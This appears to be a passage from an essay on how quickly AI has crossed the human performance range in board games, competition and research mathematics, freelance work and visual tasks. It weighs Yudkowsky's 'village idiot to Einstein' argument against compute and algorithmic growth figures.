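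This sample is small and consists mostly of games. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, it is hard to enlarge partly because researchers have compared programs only with experts on some tasks, so nobody knows when the programs passed beginners. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers only the top of the range. It reports that programs that diagnose this eye disease from photographs started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it.

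Computers also became much faster during these decades. The 1957 chess program ran on an IBM 704, which carried out about 40,000 instructions a second. An ordinary PC in 2006 managed several billion, roughly 100,000 times as many. In a 2013 study of six areas of computing, including chess and Go, Grace found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware. Even with improvements in both, progress took decades, which is strong evidence against AI crossing the human range almost instantly, at least in board games.

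### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

Language models have moved through the human range in mathematics much faster. In 2021 the best of them solved about 7% of MATH, a set of problems from American school competitions. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives scores of 40% for a computer science PhD student and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a sample of the problems in September 2024. Models therefore went from passing the student's score to passing the medallist's in a little over two years, though one student is a poor guide to students in general.

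In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, with help from a geometry program, solved four of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. One of the four was so hard that only five of the 609 human contestants solved it, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). In July 2025 the company's general-purpose model Gemini Deep Think solved five of that year's six problems, a gold-medal score, and so did an OpenAI model.

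By the end of 2025, AI had still made less progress in research. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) describes how OpenAI seemed to have solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but its model had only found existing solutions online. Ten days later, another company's model solved one itself in six hours. But Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the Erdős problems, judged that problem to be about as hard as a competition question.

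Within a year, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a well-known Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, and two organisations certified it the next day using several independent checking programs, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

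Experts had not expected this so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven famous Millennium problems by the end of 2026.

AI went from Minerva's 50% on school competition problems to the Riemann proof in less than four and a half years. That is about a tenth of the time chess took, but still a matter of years. The proof doesn't show when AI alone passed the best mathematicians, because a person helped. According to International Business Times, Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond what he could follow.

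### Paid work and easy questions

Progress on ordinary paid work started later. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

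That is a sixteenfold rise, but the best model still did worse than the professional on almost three projects in five. AI has therefore been employable but limited for at least a year, a condition that Grace's version of the argument rules out. The index doesn't include beginners, so we can't use it to measure how long AI takes to cross the whole human range.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work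 to better work by people.

The same models can fail at things that nearly everyone finds easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are simple for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every try. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

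Other tests also suggest that perception is a weakness for AI models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failures on questions about pictures. Misreading what was visible accounted for 53% and faulty abstract reasoning for only 5%. Most of the rest involved things a viewer has to infer, such as a hidden object or someone's intention. On 16% of the items in *HumanSightBench* (2026), none of the eight models succeeded, even with three attempts each.

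But AI has scored higher than people on some visual questions. *FlowBench* (2026) asked about distances between objects, such as how many lie within a given range. People answered 71% of such questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 86%, though they answered different selections of questions.

Reliability is uneven as well. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and errors were independent, the model would answer about 91% correctly on a single attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but has trouble inferring what its user wants.

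### Yudkowsky's reassessment

In 2025 a user on X wrote that recent years had proved Yudkowsky's chart of the village idiot and Einstein completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap between them, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but added that the gap had still taken up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

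Yudkowsky also pointed out that he had won a bet on the subject, apparently the one with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI would reach gold level at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. In early 2022 Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano at less than 8%. When something happens that one forecaster thought twice as likely as the other did, the odds that the first has the better model should double, which would raise a probability of 50% to 67%. The result is some evidence for Yudkowsky's model, but both men had expected AI to fall short of gold.

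The concession puzzled some readers, who had always taken the chart to be about how much room there is above Einstein. They saw no evidence about that in what AI had done by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the time AI takes to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

Others thought a few years was still very fast, which is true compared with 75 years, but people in this debate used to discuss much shorter periods. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had predicted a jump to far beyond human ability in weeks or hours. Scott Alexander illustrated a sudden takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. Those scenarios mostly concerned an AI that rapidly improves itself, so years of progress led by human developers can't refute them. That slower progress does count against the simpler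 claim that the human range is so narrow that AI would pass through it almost unnoticed.

The Riemann proof makes Yudkowsky's original view look somewhat better than it did in 2025. If GPT-4o was at the village idiot's level and the proof marks Einstein's, AI took two and a half years to get from one to the other, or about 3% of its history. But that holds only for mathematics, and GPT-4o already knew far more mathematics than any village idiot.

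### Other explanations for the pace

One explanation is that the human range is wide. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that on many tasks the median practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's analysis gives this some support. It places people and models on one scale of ability at technical and scientific tests, where an average person scores 0.55, a specialist with a PhD 2.54 and a top performer 4.53, so the top performer is as far above the specialist as the specialist is above the average person. On the analysis's trend lines, the best models passed the average person in December 2022 and the specialist in May 2025, and would pass the top performer in October 2027.

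Most of the human groups in that analysis have only two to four scores, so their positions are rough. The forecast already looks too slow in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, more than a year before the forecast date. The 2026 results therefore suggest that the human range in mathematics is narrower than the wide-range view holds. Epoch's tests are more compatible with a wide range in the judgment that research requires.

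Another explanation is that models trained on human writing reach roughly human level quickly and then slow down. The internet contains many examples of ordinary thinking but few of brilliant thinking, so further gains require better data or new methods. On this view, the slowdown results from how developers train language models and is weak evidence of how far apart human minds are.

Critics replied in 2025 that they saw no slowdown. IEEE Spectrum's *Large Language Models Are Improving Exponentially* describes METR's finding that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling steadily, about every seven months. The 2026 results support the critics. Progress in mathematics sped up after models reached the level of good human students, and METR has since found faster improvement at Anthropic. But a computer can check a proof, so a model can learn from its own attempts without brilliant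 human examples. AlphaProof trained this way on about 80 million mathematical statements. The explanation may still be partly right where answers are harder to check, as in choosing a research question.

Another proposal is that models learn more slowly than people and need more data, but can compete with them because they know so many facts and techniques. If so, AI crossed the human range slowly because it was accumulating knowledge, and a small difference in the brain could still separate an average person from a genius.

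Evidence from 2026 is mixed on this. OpenAI's October results included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that its proof combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. Great knowledge should make such combinations possible. But the proof of the full hypothesis looked quite different to Keating at first glance.

Newer results from tests of learning also count against the proposal. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out the rules of small games for themselves, so prior knowledge should help less. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The best students still outscored AI agents in Learn2Play Bench. Models may therefore not yet match the best human learners, but it is getting harder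 to call their learning weak.

The remaining explanation is that no single scale fits both people and machines. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab left 8 of 38 tests out of its main analysis, mostly because they were easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, the average person ranked above the specialists. The average person had mostly taken common-sense tests, which counted as very difficult because AI did badly on them, while the specialists had mostly taken hard science exams.

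*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses a similar oddity in the usual picture of intelligence as a single line, where a program that beats every human at one task still ranks below us because it can do only that task. This helps explain why people disagree about whether AI has reached human level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in February in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, but in November One Useful Thing still rated a much stronger model only "almost" there.

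Uneven abilities can also make AI's crossing of the human range look slower than it is. Suppose a job has ten parts, and each year AI starts on a new part and goes from the worst human level to the best at it. Its average over the job will take ten years to cross the human range. Alexander considered an explanation like this in 2017, but found it odd that the average of very good and very bad performance should so often fall within the human range.

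The 2026 results are the clearest evidence for this explanation, because the same generation of models proves famous theorems and misreads simple pictures. But the explanation may not stay true. If AI soon becomes better than people at almost everything, a single line will again describe the broad trend well enough, regardless of the order in which AI gained its skills.

### What the speed leaves out

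Even a very fast crossing of the human range wouldn't show that small changes to a mind are enough, because AI developers have been making large ones. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grows four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, it would have grown about 750-fold between Minerva and the Riemann proof. Epoch has also estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, which would reduce it about 100-fold over the same period. Together, the two trends would multiply effective compute by roughly 75,000.

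Ordinary computers used to double in power about every two years. At that rate, a 75,000-fold increase would take about 32 years, which is close to the time Go and draughts programs took to cross the human range. So language models may have crossed the range in mathematics faster simply because developers increased their resources faster, and the ranges could be equally wide.

Recent progress can be a small part of AI's total progress or nearly all of it, depending on the unit used to measure it. The comparison below starts with the Perceptron of 1957, an early neural network that took somewhat less than a million operations to train. Minerva took about 2.5 × 10²⁴.

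| Measure of the distance from 1957 to November 2026 | Share covered since June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Years | 6% |
| Tenfold increases in training computation | 14% |
| Total increase in training computation | 99.9% |

Yudkowsky's 7% uses the first measure. That measure is a natural way to estimate how much warning people will get, but a poor way to judge how different two minds have to be.

Training data, staff and spending also grew. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Llama 3 was trained on 50 times as many four years later. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in late 2023 to several thousand. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

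The best human mathematicians don't have brains anywhere near 75,000 times the size of other people's, so a much smaller difference must separate them from the rest. AI developers may have missed a similarly small change that would have improved their models as much, or there may have been no such change to find. The speed at which AI passed through the human range is compatible with both possibilities.

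To tell these apart, developers could train a model with the methods of 2026 but only as much computation as Minerva used. Epoch estimates that better methods account for about two of the roughly five tenfold increases in effective compute. If the model performed much better than this estimate predicts, that would suggest that design changes matter more than Epoch estimates. The result would support the argument from variation only if a few small changes, rather than the combined work of thousands of researchers, produced most of the gain.
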